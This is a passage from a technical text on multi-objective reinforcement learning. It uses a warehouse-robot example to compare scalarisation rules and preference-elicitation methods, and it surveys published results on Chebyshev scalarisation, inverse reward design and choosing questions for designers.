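If the safety floor of 4 applies to the average, the robot spends more than half its days on the policy with a safety score of 1. If the floor stands for a legal limit or for the chance of crushing someone's foot, the designer presumably didn't mean this. Random variation can also put some shifts below the floor, even when the robot never switches policies. If B's safety were 2 on half its shifts and 6 on the other half, it would average 4 but break the floor half the time. If every shift had to meet the floor, the robot would have to run C. A designer can also choose a rule in between, such as requiring 95% of shifts to meet the floor.

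Learning algorithms often enforce an average floor by Lagrangian relaxation. They add λ × (safety − c) to the throughput, raising λ when safety is below c and lowering it when safety is above c. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. For the robot, A scores highest when λ is below 6/7, C between 6/7 and 3/2, and D above 3/2. These values of λ correspond to the earlier switch points, w = 7/13 and w = 0.4. B does not score highest at any λ. If the designer has ruled out mixtures and set the floor at 4, the procedure can swing between A and C indefinitely and miss the policy she asked for. An engineer who checked each policy against the floor would find it at once.

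### Priority orders

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance. The system maximises the first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word. The robot runs D if safety ranks first and A if throughput does.

Under this rule, no gain in throughput is worth any loss of safety, however small, so a policy at (0, 10.01) would beat D. Few designers who say they want this would act on it, since the safest robot is probably one that never leaves its charging station. The lower objectives also have almost no influence, because they only break ties, and exact ties hardly ever occur when scores are noisy estimates of real numbers.

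Capping the first objective makes the order more useful. If safety above 4 counts only as 4, then B, C and D tie on safety, and B wins on throughput. This thresholded order gives the same result as the floor rule whenever some policy can meet the threshold. If the designer demands a safety of 12, the floor rule has no solution, but the thresholded order still selects D, which comes closest.

### Maximin and soft maximin

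Maximin ranks each policy by its lowest score, which is 1 for A and D and 4 for B and C, so B and C tie. Leximin, the usual tie-break, compares the second-lowest scores, and C wins with 8 to B's 7. Maximin is Chebyshev with equal weights and the same ideal score on every objective, so the tie falls at the point where Chebyshev switches from C to B.

Maximin compares a throughput score directly with a safety score, so the choice of units affects how much each objective counts, even though the rule has no explicit weights and can look neutral. If an engineer counts throughput in units twice as large, the lowest scores become 1, 3.5, 2 and 0.5, and B wins outright.

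Under maximin, improving any score but the lowest has no effect. Soft maximin instead adds up concave functions of the scores, so a very low score reduces the total greatly, but a high one still adds something. One version sets each objective's zero point at a level that counts as neither good nor bad. A score x above zero contributes ln(x + 1), and a negative x contributes 1 − e^(−x).

With the zero points at 5 for both objectives, A is 5 above on throughput and 4 below on safety. The gain adds 1.8 to its total and the loss subtracts 53.6. B's total is −0.62 and C's is −0.33, so C ranks first. If the designer instead regards a throughput of 6 and a safety of 4 as neutral, B scores 0.69 and C scores −4.78, so B ranks first. Asking her for zero points may be easier than asking for weights, because "What level would you regard as acceptable?" is an ordinary question. But she may not realise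 that her answers determine the trade-off.

### Why these rules are harder to optimise

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion, which defines a state's value as the highest available sum of an action's reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each state needs only one number to summarise its future. This works when a weighted sum combines the objectives, because the utility of the total reward equals the sum of the utilities at each step.

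Applying a non-linear rule to each step and adding the results can rank plans differently from applying it to the totals. Suppose a run lasts two days and the designer values the lower of the total scores on two objectives. One plan earns (2, 2) on both days. Another earns (6, 0) on the first day and (0, 6) on the second. If a learner applies the rule to each day and adds the results, the steady plan gets 4 and the uneven one gets 0. But the actual totals are (4, 4) and (6, 6), so the uneven plan is better by the designer's rule, with 6 against 4.

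When the rule applies to each run, an engineer can restore the recursion by adding the rewards earned so far to the state and giving the utility of the totals as a reward at the end. This can make the model much larger. A warehouse model with 1,000 states grows to about 10 million states when two totals are added, each of which can be any whole number from 0 to 100.

Memory of past rewards doesn't help when the rule applies to averages. For example, the robot might start each shift at the north or south dock with equal probability and be able to run A or C from either. If the designer values the lower of the two average scores, she gets 1 if the robot always runs A, 4 if it always runs C, and 4.5 if it runs A from one dock and C from the other. The best choice at the north dock therefore depends on what the robot does at the south dock on other days, which a method that solves one state at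 a time can't take into account.

For small problems with known transition probabilities, there is a way round this. As in Grand-Clément's proof, value vectors are linear in the frequencies with which a policy visits states and takes actions. If the designer accepts randomised policies, an engineer can therefore use linear programming to minimise the largest weighted shortfall over all attainable frequencies. A floor on an average value adds one more linear constraint. When the model is unknown and the policy is a neural network, neither the linear program nor its guarantees are available. Hairi and colleagues note that even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is then NP-hard to find. Their algorithm is designed to find a Pareto-stationary policy instead, meaning that no small change to the network's parameters would improve every objective at once, but such a policy can still be far from the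 Pareto front.

### Results from training

In theory, Chebyshev scalarisation can reach policies that a weighted sum can't, but recent experiments suggest that learners often don't benefit from this. Murillo-González and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to look for scattered objects while limiting its exposure and exploring the area. They used eight sets of weights and five training runs, and measured hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the results dominate, where higher is better.

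| Rule | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Plain Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Their adaptive method | 0.291 |

Plain Chebyshev did much worse than the weighted sum, and the smooth version caught up only when μ was so large that it was nearly a weighted sum. The adaptive method reduces μ during training but raises it again whenever too many pairs of objectives have opposing gradients.

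The jump to 0.291 seems to have depended more on the handling of conflicting gradients than on the precise rule, at least on this task. When the team kept the adaptive smoothness but removed a step that strips conflicting components out of the gradients, hypervolume fell to 0.187. When they instead fixed the smoothness μ at values from 0.01 to 10 and kept the rest of the method, it was between 0.262 and 0.290.

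The evidence from GraphAllocBench is more favourable to smooth Chebyshev, but limited. The benchmark has 19 problems in which a learner allocates a city's resources among competing demands. Jiang and colleagues tried several scalarizations and report that smooth Chebyshev achieved hypervolume most robustly when the front was highly non-convex. They give no figures for that comparison, but they do compare four complete algorithms, one of which combines smooth Chebyshev with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. That combination reached the full ideal hypervolume on a baseline problem with a smooth, convex front.

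On two of the hardest problems, which had sparse rewards and non-convex, broken fronts, the algorithm had the best average of the four but reached only 28% and 30% of the ideal, compared with 21% and 20% for the next best. Results varied widely between runs. On one of these problems, the learner often spent resources on a demand without reaching the level at which the reward begins. Pareto Set Learning, a rival algorithm, had the higher hypervolume on 11 of the 16 problems on which the two were compared. The algorithms differ in much more than their scalarization, so these numbers don't isolate its effect.

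Ambadkar and colleagues report outright failures in trying to build four non-linear rules into PPO. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy by clipping the incentive to make larger changes. It works from advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average.

- A log-sum-exp rule, a close relative of smooth Chebyshev, either behaved like a weighted sum or produced updates that were too large, depending on its setting.
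- An anchor rule added the gap between the policy's expected return and a stored target to each advantage. The gap is the same for every action in a given state, so it carries no information about which action is better.
- Weights based on Nash bargaining, a solution concept from cooperative game theory, grow as an objective gets close to its worst value. Small errors in the estimated values then caused large swings in the weights.
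- A hybrid applied a non-linear rule only where PPO wasn't clipping, and training became unstable as objectives moved in and out of that region.

They attribute the failures to engineers tuning PPO's clipping limit for fixed weights, when all these rules change the effective weights from one batch to the next. This is plausible, but they describe the failures in words without reporting scores, and they leave testing Chebyshev itself to future work. Jiang and colleagues did train PPO with smooth Chebyshev, perhaps because they applied the rule to the reward and left PPO's internal calculations alone. Applied this way, the rule makes the learner add up the utilities of separate steps. This is reasonable for a city whose objectives describe its current allocation, but it would be wrong for the two-day plans above.

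Ambadkar and colleagues got better results by keeping the weighted sum but applying the weights after PPO's clipping step instead of before it. Suppose two objectives have equal weights and an action has an advantage of +1 on one and −0.9 on the other. The usual method combines these into +0.05 before clipping. If the policy has already moved past the clipping limit towards this action, the combined advantage has no effect on the update. If PPO instead clips each objective separately and then applies the weights, the negative advantage still moves the policy away from the action. In a simulated humanoid that had to balance speed against energy use, this change raised hypervolume from 150,000 to 376,000.

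So part of the weighted sum's apparent limit is a training problem. The geometric limit remains, as Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters most to a designer who rules out randomisation or judges each run separately.

### Is a combined vector just one reward?

Sutton's reward hypothesis, discussed earlier, gives a reason to doubt that several objectives need special treatment. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising one cumulative reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it.

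Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept reward maximisation as a framework but reject the assumption that the reward can be a single number, because they think this assumption fails to account for parts of biological and computational intelligence. They also argue that building a generally intelligent system on one scalar reward would bring unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

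Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected that a system which combines its vector into one number before acting is still maximising a scalar. The objection seems right on that point. A robot that follows the Chebyshev rule maximises a score, and if the weights or the ideal point are wrong, it will maximise the wrong score as fully as any other maximiser would.

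There are two exceptions, where no single number can represent the preference. One is the incomparability described earlier. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so scores cannot distinguish a refusal to choose between A and D from indifference between them.

The other exception is a strict lexicographic order over continuous scores, which no real-valued function can represent. Suppose safety comes first and some function u represents the order. At each level of safety, u would have to rise as throughput goes from 0 to 1, so each level would need its own interval of values, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational numbers, so u can't exist. This exception matters little in practice, because with four policies, or with scores that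 a computer rounds, a large enough weight on safety reproduces the order exactly.

Even when a single score exists, it may not be the kind of reward that reinforcement learning needs, which arrives step by step and adds up. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that a Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives.

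The expected total of any Markovian reward is linear in a policy's visit frequencies. If a task ranks policies by their value vectors alone, two policies with the same vector must tie, so a reward that expresses the task must give them the same expected total. A total that is linear in the frequencies and depends only on the value vector must be a weighted sum of the vector's entries, plus a constant.

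In the warehouse example, maximin on average scores ranks a fair coin flip between A and C above either option alone. No scalar reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin flip's expected total is the average of the totals for A and C, so it can't exceed both. A scalar reward can't reproduce an average floor of 4 either, for the same reason. The coin flip again ranks above both options, because it meets the floor and has more throughput than C, while A fails the floor.

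The result concerns the ranking of all the policies. An engineer can easily make one chosen policy, B, optimal by giving the robot one point whenever it does what B would do. But the engineer must already have found B, and the reward doesn't sensibly indicate which of the other policies is next best.

Skalse and Abate's result also assumes that the reward depends only on the original state and action. If the designer judges each run separately, an engineer can add the totals earned so far to the state, as described above, and a scalar reward then works. But if she judges averages across runs, this doesn't help, because the expected total for a coin toss is still an average of the totals for its two outcomes.

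A defender of scalar reward could reply that the designer is irrational, because strictly preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. But she may be thinking of a month of shifts as one run, in which fast days and safe days make up for each other. A utility for the month's totals violates no axiom, and a scalar reward can express it if the robot keeps track of the whole month. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long a run is, which only the designer can say.

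Vamplew and colleagues make a practical argument that holds however this question is answered. An agent that has learned about its objectives separately can adapt when their relative importance changes. If the warehouse designer raises her floor from 4 to 5, such a system can simply look up C.

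## Asking the designer and turning answers into weights

A designer who can't state w can still answer questions, and the engineer can work out which values of w would explain her answers.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Interpreting a choice requires knowing the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. If the designer compares two recordings of the robot, the options are the recordings. If she writes down a weight, the options are all the weights she could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it would produce. If she switches the robot off, the other option was to let it carry on, so she presumably prefers that it stop then rather than finish what it was doing.

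Suppose the designer's true w is 0.45, so that C scores 6.2, D 5.95, B 5.35 and A 5.05. If she never made a mistake, she would answer as follows. (A trajectory is one recorded run, which for the robot is one shift.)

| Question | Her answer | What it implies about w | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| What weight should throughput have? | "About half" | Little by itself | Judging an abstract rate of exchange |
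| One shift of A or one of C? | C | Below 0.54, if both shifts were typical | Watching two shifts |
| Policy A or policy C? | C | Below 0.54 | Grasping how each policy behaves over many shifts |
| Five shifts of A or five of C? | C | Below 0.54, with less risk from an odd shift | Watching ten shifts |
| Rank all four policies | C, D, B, A | Between 0.4 and 0.5 | Keeping four policies in mind |
| A robot trained with w = 0.2 or with w = 0.9? | 0.2 | Below 0.5 | Seeing what each weight produces (D and A) |

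The ranking narrows w more than any single comparison because the order of the losing policies also depends on w. For example, D beats A only when w is below 0.5. While C is available, the robot runs C either way. If C became unavailable, a designer with a w of 0.45 would want D and one with 0.52 would want A.

Most of these questions ask the designer to compare options rather than give a number. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that people find it unnatural to say they like a film "0.4 much", and that such scores shift with mood and even the weather. People find it easier to say which of two films they prefer, and these comparisons are typically more consistent over time.

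### Cutting the space of weights

If the designer answers without error, "C over A" means that C has the higher weighted sum. The value vector of C minus that of A is (−6, 7), so

−6w + 7(1 − w) > 0, which gives w < 7/13.

If the designer also prefers C to D, w must be above 0.4. After these two answers, the engineer still doesn't know w to within a tenth, but does know that C is the best policy. With three objectives, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more objectives, the cut is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a plane. In both cases, the two options tie at the weights on the cut, and the engineer discards the weights on the side where the rejected option scores higher.

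A demonstration can provide several comparisons at once. If the designer drives the robot herself and behaves like C, an engineer can infer that she prefers C to every other way she could have driven. Jeon and colleagues warn that this inference depends on correctly guessing which options she had. She may have driven like C because she didn't know how to drive like D.

This method cannot recover from a mistaken answer, because each cut is permanent. If a designer with a w of 0.45 misreads a recording and picks A over C, the engineer discards every w below 7/13, including the true one. Her later answers may then contradict the mistake and leave no weights at all, or they may happen to agree with it, so nobody notices.

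### Updating on a noisy answer

To allow for mistakes, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better option is only more likely to win:

P(C over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (C's score − A's score))).

β measures how reliable the answers are. At β = 0 the designer is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the model approaches the error-free case. Jeon and colleagues use the same exponential form for choices among any number of options. They start from a person who is satisfied with an option close enough to the best, and derive the form as the maximum-entropy model of that person's choices, which is the model that adds the fewest assumptions.

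An engineer starts with a probability for each candidate w, multiplies it by the chance of the observed answer under that w, and divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all equally likely at first, and β is 1.

| Candidate w | C's lead over A | Chance of "C over A" | Belief after "C over A" | Belief after "C over D" as well |
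|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.957 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | −2.1 | 0.109 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Treating "C over A" as error-free would have eliminated 0.7 and left 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely. The noisy update leaves 0.7 with a 6% probability. It favours 0.3 over 0.5 because C leads A by more at 0.3, so the designer is less likely to have chosen C by mistake.

A policy's score is linear in w, so its expected score under these beliefs equals its score at the average w. After the first answer, that average is 0.3996, just below the point at which C and D tie. D's expected score is then 0.002 higher than C's, so a robot that maximised expected score would switch from C to D, although the designer has just praised C and nobody has asked her about D. The second answer raises the average to 0.435, and C again has the higher expected score.

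The assumed reliability, β, greatly affects the result. The first answer gives beliefs of 0.52, 0.48 and almost 0 with β = 5, but 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29 with β = 0.1. An engineer who overrates the designer's reliability will therefore become confident too early. The right β also depends on the scores' units, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

Some methods look for the single w that makes the designer's answers most likely, instead of assigning probabilities to different values of w. This maximum-likelihood estimate can be badly wrong after a few answers. The answer "C over A" is most likely when C's lead is largest, which happens at w = 0, so that one answer is enough to put all the weight on safety.

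### Rankings against pairs

Rankings take more effort, and Zintgraf and colleagues tested whether they are worth it. They model utility with a Gaussian process, which gives each value vector an estimated utility and a range of uncertainty. Utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum; they assume only that more of every objective is better. They build this in by adding comparisons that the designer never sees, in which each option beats an imaginary one with the worst level of every objective and loses to one with the best. They also tried an equally weighted sum as a first guess, which helped early on but hindered the model later, so they dropped it after five questions.

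Each round introduces one new option. In the pairwise version, the designer compares it with her favourite so far. In the ranking version, she inserts it into an ordered list of everything she has seen. In the clustering version, she picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups such as good and bad. In another version, she ranks only the top few.

With simulated designers and five objectives, all the alternatives to pairwise comparison found better options and did so sooner. The advantage was particularly clear when the answers were noisy. Full ranking generally did best, although at high noise it wasn't significantly better than clustering or ranking the top few. Part of the advantage over pairwise comparison may come from the simulation. When a simulated designer ranks options, she judges all of them again in each round, with new random errors, so she can correct old mistakes, but when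 she compares pairs, she judges only her current favourite again.

The team then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose among job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They followed a written description of an imaginary person's preferences, so the researchers could score the results. In the one minute allowed for each format, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three formats led to jobs of similar quality, so each ranking question seems to yield more information than a pairwise one.

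Ranking was the most common first choice, even though slightly more participants found it too much effort than the other formats. Participants most often felt that the program understood them when they compared pairs. Clustering was the least popular format, which surprised the researchers because they had expected it to be the easiest.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also tried the pairwise and ranking versions on a real problem. They chose among 75 traffic-light settings for one of the city's busiest areas, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queues in different directions. The researchers had simulated 256 settings and removed the dominated ones, which left these 75. The experts looked at 22 and 20 options in the pairwise version before they were satisfied, and at 8 and 12 in the ranking version. Both preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting when ranking,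 but at different ones when comparing pairs. The agreement under ranking is encouraging if both experts wanted the same thing from the traffic lights, but nobody knows whether they did.

### Groups of trajectories

A designer who sees only one shift under each policy may see the better policy on a bad day. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) let people compare groups of trajectories instead. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object, and its weights cover five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety. They trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so adapting the robot to a new person requires an estimate of that person's weights but no further training.

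In each round, the program generates two groups of trajectories from different weights, say one group that favours safety and one that favours short paths. The person says which group she prefers, and the program discards the region of weights that produced the other group. After the last round, it searches the remaining region for the weights that make all the answers most likely.

The researchers compared the estimates with weights that human experts set for five scenarios, such as searching quietly at midnight while a child sleeps. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors have the same proportions. They also showed people a scenario with two trajectories, one of which was produced for that scenario. The win rate is how often people preferred the one produced for that scenario, and guessing would give 0.5.

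| Feedback | Answers | Trajectories watched | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One demonstration | 1 | none | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Written instruction, turned into weights by ChatGPT | 1 | none | 0.614 | 0.600 |

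Hwang and colleagues describe groups of two as 17.8% more effective than single pairs. This is the relative increase in win rate, from 0.552 to 0.650, or about ten percentage points. The three versions with 100 trajectories require the same amount of watching, so grouping reduces the number of answers the person must give but not the viewing time.

The similarity of 0.358 for single pairs is suspiciously low. The experts' sample answers give one or two objectives most of the weight, as in (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If the target weights looked like this, weighting all five objectives equally, without asking any questions, would score about 0.71. The estimates from single pairs also had a concentration score of 0.8 regardless of the number of answers, and an ordinary Gini index takes that value when one of five objectives has all the weight. This looks like the maximum-likelihood problem described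 above. Groups may therefore help partly because the discarded regions keep the estimate away from such extremes, and not only because the questions are clearer.

An early version of ChatGPT turned written instructions into weights that were further from the experts' than those from a single demonstration, but its win rate with people was surprisingly high, second only to that of groups of two. A sentence such as "my child is asleep" takes a few seconds to write, so it may be a good starting point for more precise questions.

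### Comparing whole policies

None of these methods guarantees how close the chosen policy will be to the best one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, prove such a guarantee for weighted sums. Their designer compares two whole policies and names the better one if its score is higher by more than a small amount ε. Otherwise, she says she can't tell them apart.

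A comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, the algorithm mixes policy A with a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. Running A with probability 0.5 and doing nothing otherwise is worth half as much as A, whatever the weights. If the designer can't tell whether this mixture or policy D is better, then D must be worth about half as much as A.

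Suppose ε is 0.1 and the warehouse designer's true w is 0.7, which makes A worth 7.3 and D worth 3.7. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Find a benchmark. The algorithm computes the best policy for each objective alone, here A and D, and lets the designer compare them. She prefers A. Choosing a policy that she values highly keeps the later errors small.
2. Complete the basis. The algorithm adds policies until their value vectors span all the attainable ones, so that no policy's value points in a new direction. At each step it considers directions perpendicular to the vectors it already has and adds the policy that reaches furthest along one of them. For the robot this is D. No questions are necessary.
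3. Find the value ratios. For each added policy, the algorithm searches by repeated halving for the dilution at which the designer can't tell the two options apart. It compares A with a quarter of D, with half of D and with D itself, and she prefers A each time. Then it compares D with half of A. These are worth 3.7 and 3.65, so she can't tell, and the estimated ratio is 0.5.
4. Solve for the weights. If D is worth half as much as A, then w + 10(1 − w) = 0.5 × (10w + 1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.704. With more objectives, each ratio supplies one linear equation, and a last equation fixes the overall scale.
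5. Optimise for the estimated weights. The robot runs A, which is indeed her best policy.

The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε) for k objectives. Doubling the number of objectives therefore slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons, and a more discerning designer needs only a few more.

The guarantee on the result is weaker. The designer's loss is at most a constant times (√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3), where k is the number of objectives and d is the number of policies in the basis. When d = k, the factor multiplying ε^(1/3), apart from the constant, is about 360 for two objectives and 85,000 for five. In a variant of the algorithm, the engineer ignores directions in which no policy differs much, and the factor falls to k^(13/6), or about 33 for five objectives. The engineer has to set the cut-off for ignoring a direction in advance, which requires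 an estimate of ε. The engineer can estimate ε by diluting the benchmark slightly and seeing when the designer notices.

In both bounds, halving the guaranteed loss requires an ε eight times smaller. But ε describes how finely the designer can tell options apart, so an engineer can't reduce it by asking more questions. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could improve on the cube root.

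Their assumptions are demanding. The engineer must know the transition probabilities, or learn a model of them first and accept the additional error. The designer's trade-off must be a weighted sum, and her answers must be free of noise apart from the threshold ε. When she says she can't tell two policies apart, she must mean that they are nearly equal in value, but she may say it because she hasn't made up her mind.

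The do-nothing policy could also distort the estimate in a warehouse. A parked robot moves no goods but is very safe, so it doesn't score zero on every objective. Suppose it scores (0, 10), and the engineer overlooks this. At w = 0.7, parking is then worth 3, and a half-and-half mixture of A and parking is worth 5.15 instead of 3.65. The search settles on a ratio of about 0.16, which gives an estimated w near 0.95 instead of 0.7. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable do-nothing action takes knowledge of the field. For someone choosing coffee beans, they suggest diluting the coffee with water.

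### Why weighted sets of trajectories

Nobody can tell how safe a car is by reading its policy as a list of states and actions, but single trajectories can mislead. If one policy produces good and bad runs at random and another is always mediocre, a designer who compares one run of each may prefer either policy, depending on which run of the first they happen to see.

Shao and colleagues represent each policy by a small set of weighted trajectories, chosen so that the weighted average equals the policy's value vector exactly. In their example of a trip to the airport, driving takes 40 minutes, except for the 10% of the time when an accident makes it three hours, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes, which a traveller could not learn from either kind of drive alone.

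Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that k + 1 trajectories are enough, so the warehouse robot needs at most three shifts. The algorithm finds them by extending a few short trajectories one step at a time. Whenever there are more than k + 1, it removes the surplus and adjusts the remaining weights so that the average stays the same. This avoids listing every possible trajectory, which would take far too long because the number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

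A random sample of runs would be simpler, and with enough runs its average would be nearly right, but it would probably contain no rare events. If crashes are very rare under every policy, a designer who cares only about crashes would probably see none and have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

A weighted set preserves a policy's average but not how much its results vary. For example, if a policy's safety score ranged from 1 to 7 and averaged 4 while its throughput stayed constant, a single shift with a safety score of 4 could represent it. This does no harm if the designer judges policies by a weighted sum of averages, as the method assumes. But a designer who worries about the worst shifts would have to compare policies without seeing how bad those shifts get.

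### Stated weights as evidence

Many engineers will still start from weights that someone has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating such weights as evidence about the true ones. A person who tunes a reward by trial and error has certain situations in mind, so the numbers show which behaviour she wants there and may mean little elsewhere. The model is

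P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × the true score of the behaviour that the stated weights produce),

where the behaviour is what the robot does in the training environment.

Suppose the warehouse designer can state any weight from 0 to 1 and states w = 0.5, which makes the robot run C. Of the weights she could have stated, 40% would have made it run D, 14% C and 46% A. If β = 1 and the true weight was equally likely beforehand to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, the probabilities of those weights become 0.41, 0.51 and 0.08. Stating 0.42 or 0.53 would have led to the same probabilities, because the robot would still have run C. A literal reading would assign all the probability to 0.5.

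The difference matters most when the robot meets something new. Suppose all four policies score the same on a third objective, wear on the floor, in this warehouse. The designer can give it any weight without changing the robot's behaviour, so the weight she chooses is no evidence of how much she cares about wear. In the formula, the equal scores multiply the likelihood of every possible statement by the same factor, which cancels out. If the robot later moves to a building with a delicate wooden floor, a literal reading would apply an untested weight. Under inverse reward design, the weight is still uncertain, and the robot can avoid the wood or ask.

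Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. In a world without lava, the designer trains a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The robot then enters a world with lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava. A robot that combines the researchers' inference with cautious planning, which avoids places whose value is very uncertain, goes around it. In another version, two sensors that always agreed in training disagree about certain cells. The literal robot heads for these cells because the reward relies on the sensor that classifies them as targets, while the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

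The calculation takes a lot of computing because it compares the stated weights with every alternative the designer might have stated, and each alternative requires solving a planning problem. The researchers suggest computing only the behaviour that the stated weights produce and treating it as if the designer had demonstrated it. The number β then acts as the count of these imaginary demonstrations, which rises with trust in the designer.

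The method assumes that the designer chose weights that work in training. This is reasonable if she watched the robot and adjusted the weights. If she wrote 0.5 because it is a round number and never looked at the result, the method would wrongly infer that she chose C deliberately.

### Choosing among reward functions

Even carefully chosen weights reveal only which behaviour is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, and then stops. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

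Their method offers her a few candidate reward functions at a time and asks which is best. One question might leave out the reward functions that pick the $7 flight, so that she has to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. If she picks the reward function that leads to the $8 flight, the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight. After each answer, the program updates as in inverse reward design, but the only alternatives it considers are the reward functions in the question, which takes much less computation. As with the warehouse ranking, the extra information comes from comparing options that aren't the best.

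Alice can answer by looking at the behaviour that each reward function produces, but this can be hard when the behaviours differ in many ways. In a second format, the feature query, she sets one or a few weights while the others stay fixed, perhaps using a slider that shows the effect on the robot. This lets her consider hundreds of reward functions in a single question. Mindermann and colleagues also expect the behaviours to be easier to judge than random trajectories, because each is optimal for some reward function.

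They tested the method on simulated designers in two settings. One was a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. Each simulated designer answered 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments with the same true reward.

Even with randomly chosen candidates, small sets led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Large sets did better on the first question because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training, but only small sets made the designer compare the other behaviours. Choosing sets by how much the answer was expected to reveal reduced regret substantially further. Feature queries worked well even when the designer set only one weight at a time.

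The simulated designers made errors exactly as the model assumes, with the same β the program used for inference, so the tests don't show how well real people would do. The researchers also assumed that a longer list of options doesn't make answers worse, which they call unrealistic. The method also can't solve the Lavaland problem by questions alone, because if lava never appears in training, the designer's choices among reward functions there can't reveal how much the designer dislikes it.

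In one experiment the true reward was quadratic, so it depended on hundreds of interactions between features, but the designers answered questions about weighted sums. Feature queries still gave good results when the program allowed for quadratic rewards. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it ended with very little uncertainty about its answer and high regret in the new environments.

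## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped* (2025), which is about the gaits of four-legged robots, notes that learning what someone wants from comparisons alone often takes hundreds or thousands of questions. A badly chosen question wastes the designer's time. If the warehouse designer has already shown that her w is below 0.5, the engineer learns nothing by asking "A or C?", because everyone with a w below 7/13 prefers C.

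Finding the best sequence of questions is generally computationally intractable, so most methods look only one question ahead. They score every candidate question, ask the one with the highest score, update the beliefs about w as in the previous section, and repeat. The methods differ mainly in how they score a question.

### Volume removal and information gain

In a guessing game, a good question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Volume removal applies this idea to weights:

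maximise, over questions Q, the expected value of 1 − P(q | Q, w),

where q is the designer's answer and the expectation is over the current beliefs about both q and w. For a choice between two options, this works out as 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that she picks the first. The score is highest at p = 0.5, so the method prefers questions whose answers it can't predict.

But an answer can be unpredictable because the engineer doesn't know w or because the designer may be unable to tell the options apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. In a less extreme example, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1, which nobody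 can judge by eye. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues think the method worked in practice only because its optimiser tended to get stuck on questions that scored lower but were more useful.

They proposed choosing questions by expected information gain instead:

IG(Q) = H(q | Q) − E[ H(q | w, Q) ].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the engineer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the engineer knew w, averaged over the current beliefs. A hard question has a large second term, so it scores badly.

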